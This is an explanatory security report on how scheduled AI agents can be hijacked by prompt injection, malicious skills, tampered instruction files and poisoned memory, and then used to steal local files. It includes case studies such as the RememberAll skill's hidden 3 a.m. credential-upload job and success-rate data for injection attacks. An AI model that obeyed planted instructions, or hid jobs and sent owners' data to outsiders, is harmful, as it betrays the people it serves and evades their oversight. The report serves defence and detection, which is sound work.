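# Data theft by hijacked scheduled AI agents: how local files leave unobserved, and how to prevent and detect it

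## Scheduled AI agents and how data can be stolen through them

A scheduled AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a saved instruction at set times, or when a specified event occurs, without a person starting it. People use these agents for morning briefings, weekly reports, code reviews and tidying folders. According to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), developers who wanted scheduled agents ran their own timed jobs until April 2026, when Anthropic added a cloud scheduler to its coding agent Claude Code. By August, Matan Levi's *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents* (2026) listed schedulers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

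A scheduled AI agent often has its owner's access to files, mail and chat, and it runs while the owner is asleep or out. A thief who can influence what the agent does can use that access without breaking into the owner's computer in the usual sense, and the owner is not at the screen to see it happen.

### Agents, tools, connectors and skills

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it call tools, which are functions that open a file, run a command, search the web or send a message. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. The user states a goal and rarely sees the steps in advance.

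Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the safety guide to its agent for general office work, divides tools into read tools, which fetch content, and write tools, which change something, and treats write tools as riskier. Data theft requires both, because reading a confidential file does little harm until the agent can also send the contents elsewhere. An ordinary tool for posting chat messages is enough for that.

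A connector lets an agent read from or write to an outside service such as Slack or Gmail. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. A connector usually acts as the user. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code's cloud tasks that a task's Slack messages and code changes appear under the user's name, so an odd message sent at night would look to a colleague like it came from someone they know.

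A skill is a file or package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as writing a report in the house format. According to OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, a skill preserves the method and the scheduled task sets when the work happens. Because the agent will follow a skill's instructions, it matters who wrote them.

A scheduled agent keeps its instruction and access from one run to the next. Each time a task is due, the software typically opens a new session, gives the model the saved instruction and lets it use the tools and accounts the owner chose earlier. In ChatGPT, a new Gmail message, a Slack post or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change) can also start a task, up to 30 times an hour, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. If incoming mail starts the task, anyone who knows the address can start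 a run, unless a filter on sender or subject limits which messages trigger it.

### Where a scheduled agent runs

A local task runs on the user's own machine and can read files there. The Claude desktop app checks its schedule every minute and starts any task that is due, with what Anthropic calls "direct access to your files and tools". The app must be open and the computer awake. If the computer is asleep at the set time, the app skips the run. When the computer wakes, the app starts one catch-up run, for the most recent time missed in the past seven days. A task set for nine in the morning may therefore run at eleven at night, and the owner cannot tell from the schedule alone when the agent ran. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, project automations in Codex, the company's coding agent, similarly need the app running and a copy of the project on disk.

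A cloud task runs on the provider's servers and can reach only the files, repositories and accounts connected to it. Each cloud run in Claude Code starts with a fresh copy of the chosen code repositories and continues even if the user's laptop is shut. The task's access to files is narrow, but Anthropic includes all of the user's connectors in a new cloud task by default, and the user has to remove the ones the task does not need. A task meant to label bug reports may therefore also have access to the user's mail and chat.

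The oldest arrangement uses the operating system's scheduler rather than one from an AI company. Cron on Linux and macOS, launchd on macOS, and Task Scheduler on Windows can each start a command-line agent at a set time. This is technically a local task too, but it has its own column because the AI provider does not keep the schedule. Levi points out that the provider sees these runs as ordinary sessions, and that only software on the machine can find the schedule. Commands in a user's cron file run as that user, as the Linux manual page *crontab(5)* specifies, and Levi notes that the agent may then be able to open the login keys and cloud credentials that developers keep in their home folders.

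The defaults for command-line agents differ. Claude Code, started this way, loads the same local settings as an interactive session unless the user turns that off, and Anthropic cautions that it does so without asking whether the user trusts the folder. Codex starts in a read-only sandbox (a restricted environment) and reuses the login saved on the machine, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*. Read-only access is a sensible default for preventing damage to files, but it protects less against theft because files can be stolen without being changed.

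Schedulers differ in how they handle a job that comes due while the computer is asleep. According to Apple's *Scheduling Timed Jobs*, cron waits until the job's next set time, while launchd runs a missed calendar job when the Mac wakes. Windows can wake the computer to run a task. Microsoft's *WakeToRun (settingsType) Element* adds that the screen may stay off when this happens, so the computer may look asleep to someone walking past.

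| | Local task | Cloud task | Command-line agent started by the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's machine, started by the desktop app | The provider's servers | The user's machine or a server, started by cron, launchd or Task Scheduler |
| Files it can read | Files on the machine, within its permission settings | Copies of the chosen repositories, plus whatever its connectors reach | Files that the job's user account can open, unless a sandbox or permission rule narrows this |
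| Whose identity it uses | The user's login on the machine and the user's linked accounts | The user's linked accounts | The account that owns the job, often with the agent's saved login |
| Needs the computer awake? | Yes, with the app open | No, unless it needs a local folder | Yes, though Windows can wake the machine for it |

Claude Cowork now runs scheduled tasks on Anthropic's servers by default. If the user picks a local folder, however, the "Require this computer" setting turns on, and the task runs only while the computer is awake and the desktop app is open, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. In the newer version of Claude that merges chat with Cowork, users cannot run tasks locally, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. The agent there works in the cloud and reaches connected folders through the desktop app,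 so the contents of the files it opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing.

Levi claims that a cloud routine cannot read a laptop's files. This is true of a Claude Code cloud task, which gets only a fresh copy of a repository, but not of a Cowork session with a connected folder. A defender listing scheduled tasks should group Cowork tasks of this kind with the local ones, because they can reach files on the user's disk wherever the model runs. The same care applies to ChatGPT tasks that need local files, for which OpenAI tells users to keep the computer on and the desktop app running.

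### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because a language model receives the user's request, web pages and emails as one sequence of tokens (small units of text) and has no dependable way to rank instructions by where they came from. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a user who asks for a summary of a web page that contains a request to fetch the user's private data and email it to a stranger. The model may well comply, but models do not behave identically every time, which makes the problem hard to test for.

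Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it for attacks in which the user is the victim, and distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. The US standards agency NIST calls it agent hijacking when the planted instructions make an agent take unintended, harmful actions. In a January 2026 request for information (Federal Register, 2026), NIST counted indirect prompt injection, which arrives in data rather than from the person typing, among the risks specific to systems built around machine-learning models.

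Providers defend against these attacks. Anthropic trains its models to recognise planted instructions and scans incoming content for them, but it still tells Cowork users that the chance of an attack is "non-zero". In June 2025, Willison criticised commercial filters that promise to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Models have changed a good deal since then, but his reasoning about filters does not depend on a particular model. An attacker can reword the text without limit, and a scheduled agent will read it again on its next run.

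OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) takes its definition of exfiltration from a NIST security standard: the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". For theft, the data also has to arrive somewhere the attacker can read it. A scheduled agent routinely makes legitimate transfers, such as posting a report to the team's own channel when that is its task. The same tool call may be theft if it carries different text or goes to a different channel, which is a large part of why these thefts are hard to see.

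### The three conditions for theft

Willison argues that an agent becomes dangerous in this way when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. Private data is whatever the owner would not want a stranger to read. Untrusted content is anything an attacker could have written or altered, including web pages, incoming mail, shared documents, and client files that somebody saved into a work folder. The agent can send data out through an obvious channel, such as an email tool, or a less obvious one, such as a request to load an image from a web address that contains the stolen text.

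Each capability is ordinary on its own. An agent that reads private files and can send messages, but never reads text from strangers, gives an outsider no way to send it instructions. An agent that reads the open web and posts to Slack, without access to private data, can embarrass its owner but cannot leak that data. If an agent reads both private files and hostile email but cannot send anything out, an injected instruction may spoil its work, but the data does not leave.

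In its Cowork guide, Anthropic names two requirements for a successful attack: the agent reads content from outside the user's trusted sources, and it can take actions that would harm the user. This is consistent with Willison's three conditions, because Anthropic is describing prompt injection in general, including attacks that make a fraudulent payment or delete a file. In data theft, the harmful action is sending data, so the agent must also have access to something worth sending, which is the third condition. Levi also lists three conditions: input that outsiders can influence, write access to something important, and no human check between the two. Levi's list suits a wider range of damage, but Willison's is more exact for data theft, which can happen even while a person is watching the screen, because they may not notice it.

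The three conditions make theft possible but not certain, since the model may ignore the planted text or a scanner may catch it. They are still the right thing to check first, because a defender can find them in a task's settings before its first run. Meeting all three is also easier than people expect. Willison cites a GitHub connector that met them by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open private repositories and publish a proposed code change containing what it found there.

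### What is lost when the user is away

A person working with an agent provides two protections: they approve or refuse the actions it proposes, and they can stop the session if it does something odd.

According to Levi, scheduling turns approval into configuration. The owner decides once, when setting up the task, and every later run uses that decision as a standing permission. Anthropic's instructions for local tasks show how such a permission is created. To keep later runs from stalling on unanswered prompts, the owner starts the task by hand, watches for permission prompts and picks "always allow" for each. The owner is then judging a harmless test run on that day's files and mail, but the permission will still apply on a night when the mail contains something harmful. Levi also expects permissions to accumulate, because the natural fix for a job that failed overnight is to grant whatever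 access it lacked.

Products handle the user's absence in different ways. ChatGPT may pause a task that wants to send a message until its owner approves. Claude Code's cloud tasks normally rely on a second model, a classifier, to allow or block actions that would otherwise wait for the user. When Claude Code runs from the command line with nobody to ask, it refuses any action its rules do not already allow. These safeguards are useful, but they are designed for risks that somebody foresaw. A person watching might object to the agent opening a folder simply because the folder has nothing to do with the task.

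The second protection, stopping a strange run, mostly disappears. The owner sees a finished report the next morning and probably skims it because the earlier ones were fine. The run history can also be falsely reassuring, because according to Anthropic, a cloud task is marked as succeeded if its session ended without a reported failure, whether or not the agent did what the owner asked.

It is hard to quantify how much less safe an agent is when it runs unattended. Levi, who writes on a security vendor's blog, argues from the design of these products without offering measurements, and he grants that a watching user is an imperfect detector. Anthropic tells Cowork users not to expect to check every command. But even a user who catches only, say, one attack in five while watching will catch none while asleep, and a run that takes a few minutes is over long before anybody reads about it.

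### An example: the nightly summary

Suppose a project manager sets up a local task to run at 1 a.m. every weekday. The saved instruction is to read the project folder and new email, write a page on what has changed, and post it to one Slack channel that the team reads at breakfast. The computer stays on with the desktop app open. During a test run, the manager chose "always allow" for reading mail and posting to Slack.

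The private data is easy to find. It includes the mailbox and the project folder, which holds contracts, a budget, and perhaps a settings file containing a forgotten password.

It is also the untrusted content. Anyone with the manager's address can get text to the agent, and since the task runs at the same hour each weekday, a message sent in the evening will arrive in time for the next run. The folder may also contain outsiders' text if the manager saves attachments there.

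Data can leave through the Slack connector. The manager expects the task to post to a single channel, but so far only the saved instruction sets that limit, and an agent that has accepted a stranger's instruction may not follow it. Unless something outside the model restricts the connector, the agent may be able to post wherever the manager can, including a channel shared with another company. If the task's permissions also let it run commands that use the internet, the agent could send data over the machine's own connection, and that data would not appear in Slack.

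The nightly summary meets all three conditions. Anthropic advises Cowork users not to schedule tasks that open sensitive files or send messages on their behalf, and this task does both. Yet Anthropic also lists summarizing email and processing files in a folder as common uses for scheduled tasks, and one of its examples for Claude Code ends with a post to Slack. The manager could remove a condition, but without the email the summary would miss what clients wrote that day, and without the folder it would miss the work itself. Saving the page to the manager's own disk instead of posting it would be the least disruptive change, though the team would have to wait for the manager to wake up and send it.

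## How an attacker takes over a scheduled task

An attacker could use the project manager's nightly summary to steal data without changing its schedule, permissions or saved instruction. An attacker can also change those directly. The four routes differ in what the attacker must be able to write to: the material the task reads, the list of scheduled jobs, a skill, or the file that holds the agent's instructions. They also leave different traces for investigators.

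### Poisoned material that the task reads

The attacker puts an injection into something the task will read anyway and waits for the next run. An email is enough for the nightly summary. A shared document, a public bug report or a web page that the task checks every morning would also work. The attacker needs no access to the owner's computer or accounts.

The attacker does not need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, states that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

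After the attack, the task has the same name, schedule and instruction as before. The remaining evidence is the email, document or web page that carried the attacker's instructions and, if the product logs tool calls, a record of an action the task didn't require. An email stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it, and a shared document usually has an edit history. A web page is weaker evidence because its owner can restore the harmless version before anyone looks.

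### An injection that creates or changes a schedule

If an agent can create scheduled tasks or run commands on the computer, one successful injection can create a job that keeps running. The injection could happen during an ordinary session, even while the user is at the screen, and the attacker would need to control one piece of text only once.

In *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, the security company Zenity describes an attack of this kind that it staged on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and takes instructions through chat apps. In the scenario, an employee has connected OpenClaw to their employer's Slack and Google Workspace. The attacker supplies a document that opens with ordinary business text and contains a prompt injection further down. When OpenClaw reads the document during a normal task, the injection makes it add a chat integration, a Telegram bot that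 the attacker set up in advance, and put the attacker's account on the list of users whose instructions it follows.

From then on, the attacker gives the agent instructions by chat. Zenity's researchers asked it for the files on the desktop, then had it send file contents to a server they controlled and then delete the originals. None of this required a software flaw, because OpenClaw is meant to accept new chat integrations and handle files.

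OpenClaw loads a file named SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and limits, into every interaction. Through the Telegram channel, the researchers then had the agent create a Windows scheduled task that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes, so that the agent would keep fetching new instructions from an outside server. Removing the Telegram integration no longer ended the attack. If a user had deleted the added text from SOUL.md, the task would have restored it within two minutes.

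A defender who lists only the scheduled jobs that launch an AI model would miss that job, because it edits a file and does not start the agent. It still leaves a new entry in Task Scheduler, a new chat integration in OpenClaw's configuration, and a SOUL.md whose modification time keeps changing. An alert on new schedules could catch the Task Scheduler entry. An attacker who edits an existing task instead leaves less to find, because the number of tasks and their names stay the same and only the text of one instruction changes.

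Zenity withheld the injection text and gave no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the chain works from end to end but not how often it would work.

### A skill that registers its own recurring job

An attacker can publish a skill that the user installs or lets the agent install. The skill may work as described but also set up a recurring task.

*From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes wake-up, a published OpenClaw skill advertised as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. The skill installs a file named HEARTBEAT.md and directs the agent to process it every four hours. Each time, the agent contacts an outside server for new instructions, uploads pieces of data and checks for updates. The skill also prompts the agent to recommend it to others, and the server counts how many agents each recruit brings in.

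VirusTotal judges that the current payload is probably an art project or a social experiment. But whoever runs the server can change what it sends at any time, and an agent that checks in every four hours contacts the server about 180 times a month. A user who reads the skill carefully at installation therefore learns little about what the agent will receive weeks later.

The recurring job also needs no malicious program. It uses the agent's own scheduler and written instructions, so a scan for suspicious processes may find nothing. The traces are the skill's folder, the heartbeat file, and requests to one unfamiliar address at regular intervals.

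Skills with plainly hostile code are common too. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) cites reports of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill marketplace. The paper compares a skill to an application installed on a computer, except that a skill receives all of the agent's privileges as soon as it loads.

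### A change to the file that holds the instructions

Many agents load a text file of standing instructions when they start. OpenClaw loads SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, and Codex reads the AGENTS.md in its working folder. An attacker who can add a line to such a file can steer every later run without changing the schedule.

A skill can make the change. VirusTotal describes one called devinism, whose author calls it a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread among agents. Its installer writes "reminders" into SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. If the user deletes the skill's folder, those lines may remain in the two files, and the agent will keep loading them.

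A website may also be able to do this. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The company's software had blocked a coding agent from installing a code package from a known malware campaign. Its researchers found that the agent was following instructions in the AGENTS.md file, which someone had disguised as engineering notes. According to Forever Security, the file is designed to make an agent rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent can install malware or hand over its login token.

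Nobody knew how the file had got into the Downloads folder. Forever Security's explanation is that a web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they have no such check for text files, and a coding agent that starts in that folder treats the text as instructions. Forever Security built a page that dropped the file this way and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. For the Codex test, it used the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine.

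The hostile file was on a real customer's machine, and the agent there followed its instructions, but the file's arrival from a web page is a plausible reconstruction. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and its exposure figures come from its own customers. It reports that about half of these companies run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but this figure doesn't measure how many sessions start there.

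The attack does not depend on a schedule, but a schedule would help the attacker. A local task that tidies Downloads every night opens the one folder that websites can write to. When a timed job starts Claude Code from the command line, Claude Code does not ask whether the user trusts the folder.

The attack leaves the altered file as a trace. In a code repository, the version history shows who changed an instruction file and when. The Downloads folder has no such history, so the defender has only the file's date and perhaps an entry in the browser's download list. An attacker can reach cloud tasks through the repository, because the next run copies any change merged into an instruction file.

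### Staged attacks and attacks found in use

Zenity demonstrated its takeover of OpenClaw on its own set-up. Wake-up and devinism were real skills that anyone could install, but VirusTotal did not detect either of them stealing files. The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder is the only case here of an attacker trying to harm a stranger, and Forever Security stopped the attack before any code ran.

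The *ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (MITRE, 2026), published in February, classifies attack techniques by whether they have been used in real attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues such techniques, labels one "demonstrated" if researchers have shown it and "realized" if attackers have used it. It classed malicious skills and sending data through an agent's own tools as realized, but changing an agent's configuration and poisoning its memory as only demonstrated. In one demonstrated case, the security firm HiddenLayer used a web page to put hostile instructions in the agent's future system prompts (the text that the software gives the model before each session). The Downloads case, eight months later, suggests that attackers have since begun to try configuration changes in real attacks.

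There are few documented attacks on scheduled tasks in particular. Such attacks may be rare, or few people may be checking what their agents do overnight.

### Why a fixed schedule gives the attacker more chances

An injection that fails tonight may work tomorrow. Suppose that each run of a task has the same probability p of obeying the planted text, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. A single run resists with probability 1 − p, and all n runs resist with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one run obeys is therefore

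1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 2 per cent, the chance that the attack fails on all 30 nights is 0.98^30, or about 0.55. The attacker therefore has about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in that time, and the chance passes 50 per cent on the 35th night. If incoming mail starts the task, the attack may succeed much sooner, because each new message can trigger another run.

An attacker can get extra attempts without doing any more work. A poisoned contract stays in the project folder until somebody removes it, and a task that reads the whole folder every night will read the contract each time. After one success, the attacker may not need another injection, because the hijacked run can create a new job or alter an instruction file.

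Real runs are not independent, so the formula can give a result that is too high or too low. The most obvious problem is that the same model reads the same text with the same saved instruction every night. If it recognised the trick on Monday, it will probably recognise it on Tuesday. In an extreme case, one task in fifty always follows the instructions in a certain email and the other forty-nine never do. The share of tasks that have followed them is then 2 per cent after the first night and still 2 per cent after a month.

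VentureBeat reported results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from the system card Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but far less than if each attempt had been independent, in which case the success rate would have passed 99 per cent by the 24th attempt.

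But an attacker can change the text between runs, and the choice of text matters a great deal. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested agents that had command-line access and a local file of secrets. The agents were asked to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction to upload the file. In 100 attacks, the plain instruction worked between 0 and 2 per cent of the time on all but one of the models. With forged reasoning added in the style of the model's own, the same instruction worked 56 to 70 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to models judging the source of a text largely by its style, and less by the label that marks it as outside content. In a set of 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 per cent where this confusion about the source was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. The models tested are no longer current,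 but p clearly depends on the text as much as on the model, so an attacker who sends a new email each evening has a new p each time.

Defenses can also change. The provider may replace the model or improve its scanner halfway through the month, or the owner may see a suspicious email mentioned in the agent's morning report. The formula reasonably shows that an hourly task gives an attacker more openings than a weekly one, so I would use it to compare schedules, but I would not trust it to predict when an attack will succeed.

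### How often current models obey an injection

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated September 2026, has the most useful figures here because it gives results by number of attempts. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI models, ran the test using 37 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment. It selected 1,804 competition entries that had worked across several models. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

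| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | If attempts were independent (10; 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.7%; 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 3.9%; 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 5.8%; 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, the last column uses the unrounded rate of 0.07 per cent, based on the card's counts of five successes in 7,124 runs. Its results fit the formula, but five successes are weak evidence. By the fifteenth attempt, the other two models' results are lower than the formula predicts, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

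Given 15 attempts, attackers beat Fable 5.1 in 4.1 per cent of cases when it was operating a graphical interface, 0.3 per cent when it was coding, and 0.0 per cent when it was calling tools. A nightly summary that uses mail and Slack connectors most resembles the tool-calling cases, while a task that clicks through websites belongs with the graphical interface cases.

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Most had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the extra injection protections in Anthropic's products, so a real Claude task should resist attacks somewhat better than the results in the table show.

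Attacks may succeed more often in practice, though. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, because contestants tailor their attacks to the target model and those models score badly as a result. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1 faced attacks written for other models. A thief who knows which product the victim uses can tailor an attack to it.

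OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports tests against an adaptive automated attacker that plants instructions in third-party content. The share of queries on which the model resists rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. If each nightly run amounted to one such query, the formula would turn the remaining 0.21 per cent failure rate into about a 6 per cent chance that the attacker succeeds at least once in 30 nights. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker of this type, which may inflate the result.

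Both companies have released newer models since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the card for Fable 5.1's successor in November, and PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* includes that successor in a ranking of 22 models. PromptArmor, a security company, takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones its own researchers have discovered. With five attempts per test case, attacks succeeded at these rates:

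| Model | Attack success in FrontierBreach |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (± 2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% (± 2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (± 3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% (± 5.1) |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (± 4.0) |

Claude Opus 5 appears in both tables. In Gray Swan's test, 4.8 per cent of attacks on it succeeded after 15 attempts, while in PromptArmor's, 10.0 per cent succeeded after five. The two companies used different attacks and tasks, and PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models remain vulnerable. Still, the gap suggests that a figure from one test may not apply to one's own scheduled task. The 2 per cent in the worked example is well above the single-attempt rates from Anthropic and OpenAI and a little below PromptArmor's best result, so it is reasonable for planning.

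A new model release can also be worse than the last at resisting prompt injection. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, found that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers saw similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. A scheduled task that was fairly safe when its owner set it up may be running on a different, less resistant model a few months later.

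All of these tests concern text that the agent reads while it works. Niu and colleagues also tested malicious skills and tampered memory and configuration files, which are closer to the other routes. They planted marked credentials, ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw and two related platforms with five models from late 2025 and early 2026, and checked nine output channels for the credentials. Overall, 20 to 70 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the platform and model. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without added defences, whichever model was in use. They run as code inside the agent's own process, so their instructions never pass through the model and even a better model cannot refuse them.

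### Injected instructions that stay in memory

Some assistants keep a memory of facts and preferences, which they save in one session and load in later ones. An injection that gets into this memory can affect runs long after the poisoned document is gone. OpenClaw made this easy when MITRE investigated it, because it stored web text, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how far to trust each or setting an expiry date.

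*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) splits such an attack into three stages and measures each one. First, the assistant must save a false memory while it reads a document. Then the software must retrieve that memory in a later session. Finally, the model must act on it. For example, an attacker might plant the false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

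The researchers made 700 pairs, each matching an ordinary document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. In 200 of the pairs, the false memory was meant to change how an agent uses its tools. For these, the table shows the share of attempts in which the model saved the false memory, how often the memory was retrieved when the later request was on a related subject, and how often it was then used.

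| Model | Saved | Retrieved later | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, chiefly because it seldom saved the false memory. When the software retrieved a memory it had saved, though, it acted on it more than half the time. Across the models, the full attack, from saving the memory to acting on it, succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of cases when the later request was related to the memory, and in at most 5 per cent when it was not. Memories meant to cause data theft were among the harder ones to plant.

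A person asks an assistant about many things, so a false memory about file exports may go weeks without a related request that brings it up. A scheduled task makes the same request every time. An attacker who can guess that request, which is not hard for a nightly project summary, can word the memory so that the software retrieves it on every run. The researchers did not test scheduled tasks, however.

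Pulipaka and colleagues also tested live products, using attacks picked from those that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because of that selection, the counts confirm that the results carry over to real products but don't measure how often such attacks succeed overall. All the models date from the first half of 2026.

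The researchers' best defensive instruction warned models not to form memories from outside documents. It cut the saving of these action-changing memories to 2.5 per cent or less on every model. When the attacker could adapt to the warning, the rate rose to 37.5 per cent on Kimi K2.6 and 7 per cent on GPT-5.5, but stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini. A separate model that scanned documents before the assistant read them was good at locating the planted text, which is promising for products that can accommodate the extra step.

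A poisoned memory is hard to trace. The entry looks like any other preference, and the document it came from may be months old or deleted by the time a task acts on it. Unless the product records where each memory came from, an investigator will find only an odd preference that the user does not remember expressing. This is weak evidence of an attack, because users also forget many preferences they did express.

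## How local files are collected and sent out unobserved

In February 2026, people looking for a reminder tool on ClawHub could install RememberAll, a skill that stole credentials and set up a daily job to steal them again. *We Audited the OpenClaw Marketplace. We Found a Trojan* (Ben Moha, 2026) analyzes the skill and publishes its code. Ben Moha's employer, Alice, sells a scanner for skills, but the published code lets readers check most of the account.

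### RememberAll and its daily job

The package contained a short script that turned phrases such as "in five minutes" into a schedule, and the instruction file that the agent loads. The theft started with the instruction file, which directed the agent to install a second skill, secure-sync, from the same publisher, on the pretext that reminders needed stored credentials to survive a restart. The installation ran without prompting the user and hid any errors. It left a second skill folder on the disk and an entry for secure-sync in the list of installed skills, although the user had never requested it.

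The agent then ran secure-sync's script immediately. A user who removed everything that same afternoon would have been too late to protect whatever the script found. Security software on the machine may, however, record that a script started moments after an installation.

The next step was a daily job set for 3 a.m. UTC. A reminder tool has to create scheduled jobs, so one more looks natural. An alert on every new schedule would also go off whenever the user asked for an ordinary reminder. The hour matters less than it seems, since 3 a.m. UTC is 10 p.m. in New York in winter and noon in Tokyo.

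The job's settings also helped hide it. It ran in a separate session, so its steps did not appear in the conversation that the owner reads. OpenClaw sent no notification when the job finished because result delivery was turned off. The job also used a free model, which kept its runs off the owner's bill.

OpenClaw still keeps records of such jobs. According to its current documentation, *Automations (cron)*, an enabled job appears in the scheduler's list, each run stays in the run history for seven days, and the transcript of a separate session lasts 24 hours by default. A daily job therefore always has one recent transcript, but after a week the run history no longer shows when the thefts began.

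The settings that hide a job also leave evidence. Jobs that run in a separate session announce their results by default, so if delivery is off, somebody must have turned it off. OpenClaw's diagnostic command also reports jobs that specify their own model, and any mismatch with the usual model. Turning delivery off stops only the automatic report. The agent can still use its messaging tool if it has a chat connection, so a job that never reports to its owner may be writing to somebody else.

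Each time it ran, secure-sync's script searched OpenClaw's workspace, its memory folder, the configuration folder and the home folder for two types of file where people keep passwords and access keys. It encoded each file as letters and digits, which anyone can decode, and sent it in a separate request. On the machine, this looks like a burst of file reads followed by the same number of small uploads to one address, with no changes to the files.

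The script searched only folders belonging to root, the administrator account on Linux. RememberAll's instructions also required the agent to check for secure-sync in root's home folder before running the script or creating the job. On a laptop where OpenClaw runs under an ordinary user account, an agent following the instructions literally would stop after that check. The people at risk were those who ran OpenClaw as root, which is common on rented servers and in containers.

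The uploads went to ntfy, a free service that passes messages to everyone subscribed to a named topic. The sender needs no account. According to ntfy's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, the topic name is effectively the password, and the server keeps messages for 12 hours by default. RememberAll's publisher had written the topic name into secure-sync's script, so anyone who downloaded secure-sync could read the stolen files as they arrived. A victim has to assume that someone besides the thief has the stolen passwords.

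Ben Moha used the same weakness to check that the theft worked. Ben Moha watched the topic and intercepted a real user's settings file, which contained the email address and password for a flash-card account. Ben Moha then put a decoy settings file with recognisable values on a test machine and saw it arrive. This confirmed that the skill found files and sent them out. Ben Moha doesn't specify whether the decoy left in the immediate run or the 3 a.m. run, so the evidence for the schedule comes mainly from the code.

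ClawHub has since started screening skills for malicious code. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42's report. Unit 42 also describes skills from the early campaigns that registered a scheduled job, which maintained the attacker's connection after the user removed the skill. Removing only RememberAll would probably not have stopped the attack either, because secure-sync and the daily job are separate from it.

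### Ways out compared

RememberAll used a public notification service, but an agent with ordinary tools has several other ways to send data out. The table below assumes that the task runs locally on a company network, and that the company can monitor where traffic goes and how much there is but cannot read the encrypted contents.

| Way out | What the user sees | What the network sees | Who can read the data |
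|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar server | Nothing, unless they open the record of the agent's actions | A connection to a new address | Whoever controls the server |
| A trusted service, with the attacker's account | Nothing, unless they open the record | Normal-looking traffic to a service the company uses | The holder of that account |
| A chat message through the user's connector | A message under their own name, if they look in that channel | Traffic to the chat service, or none if the connector runs on the AI provider's servers | Everyone with access to the channel |
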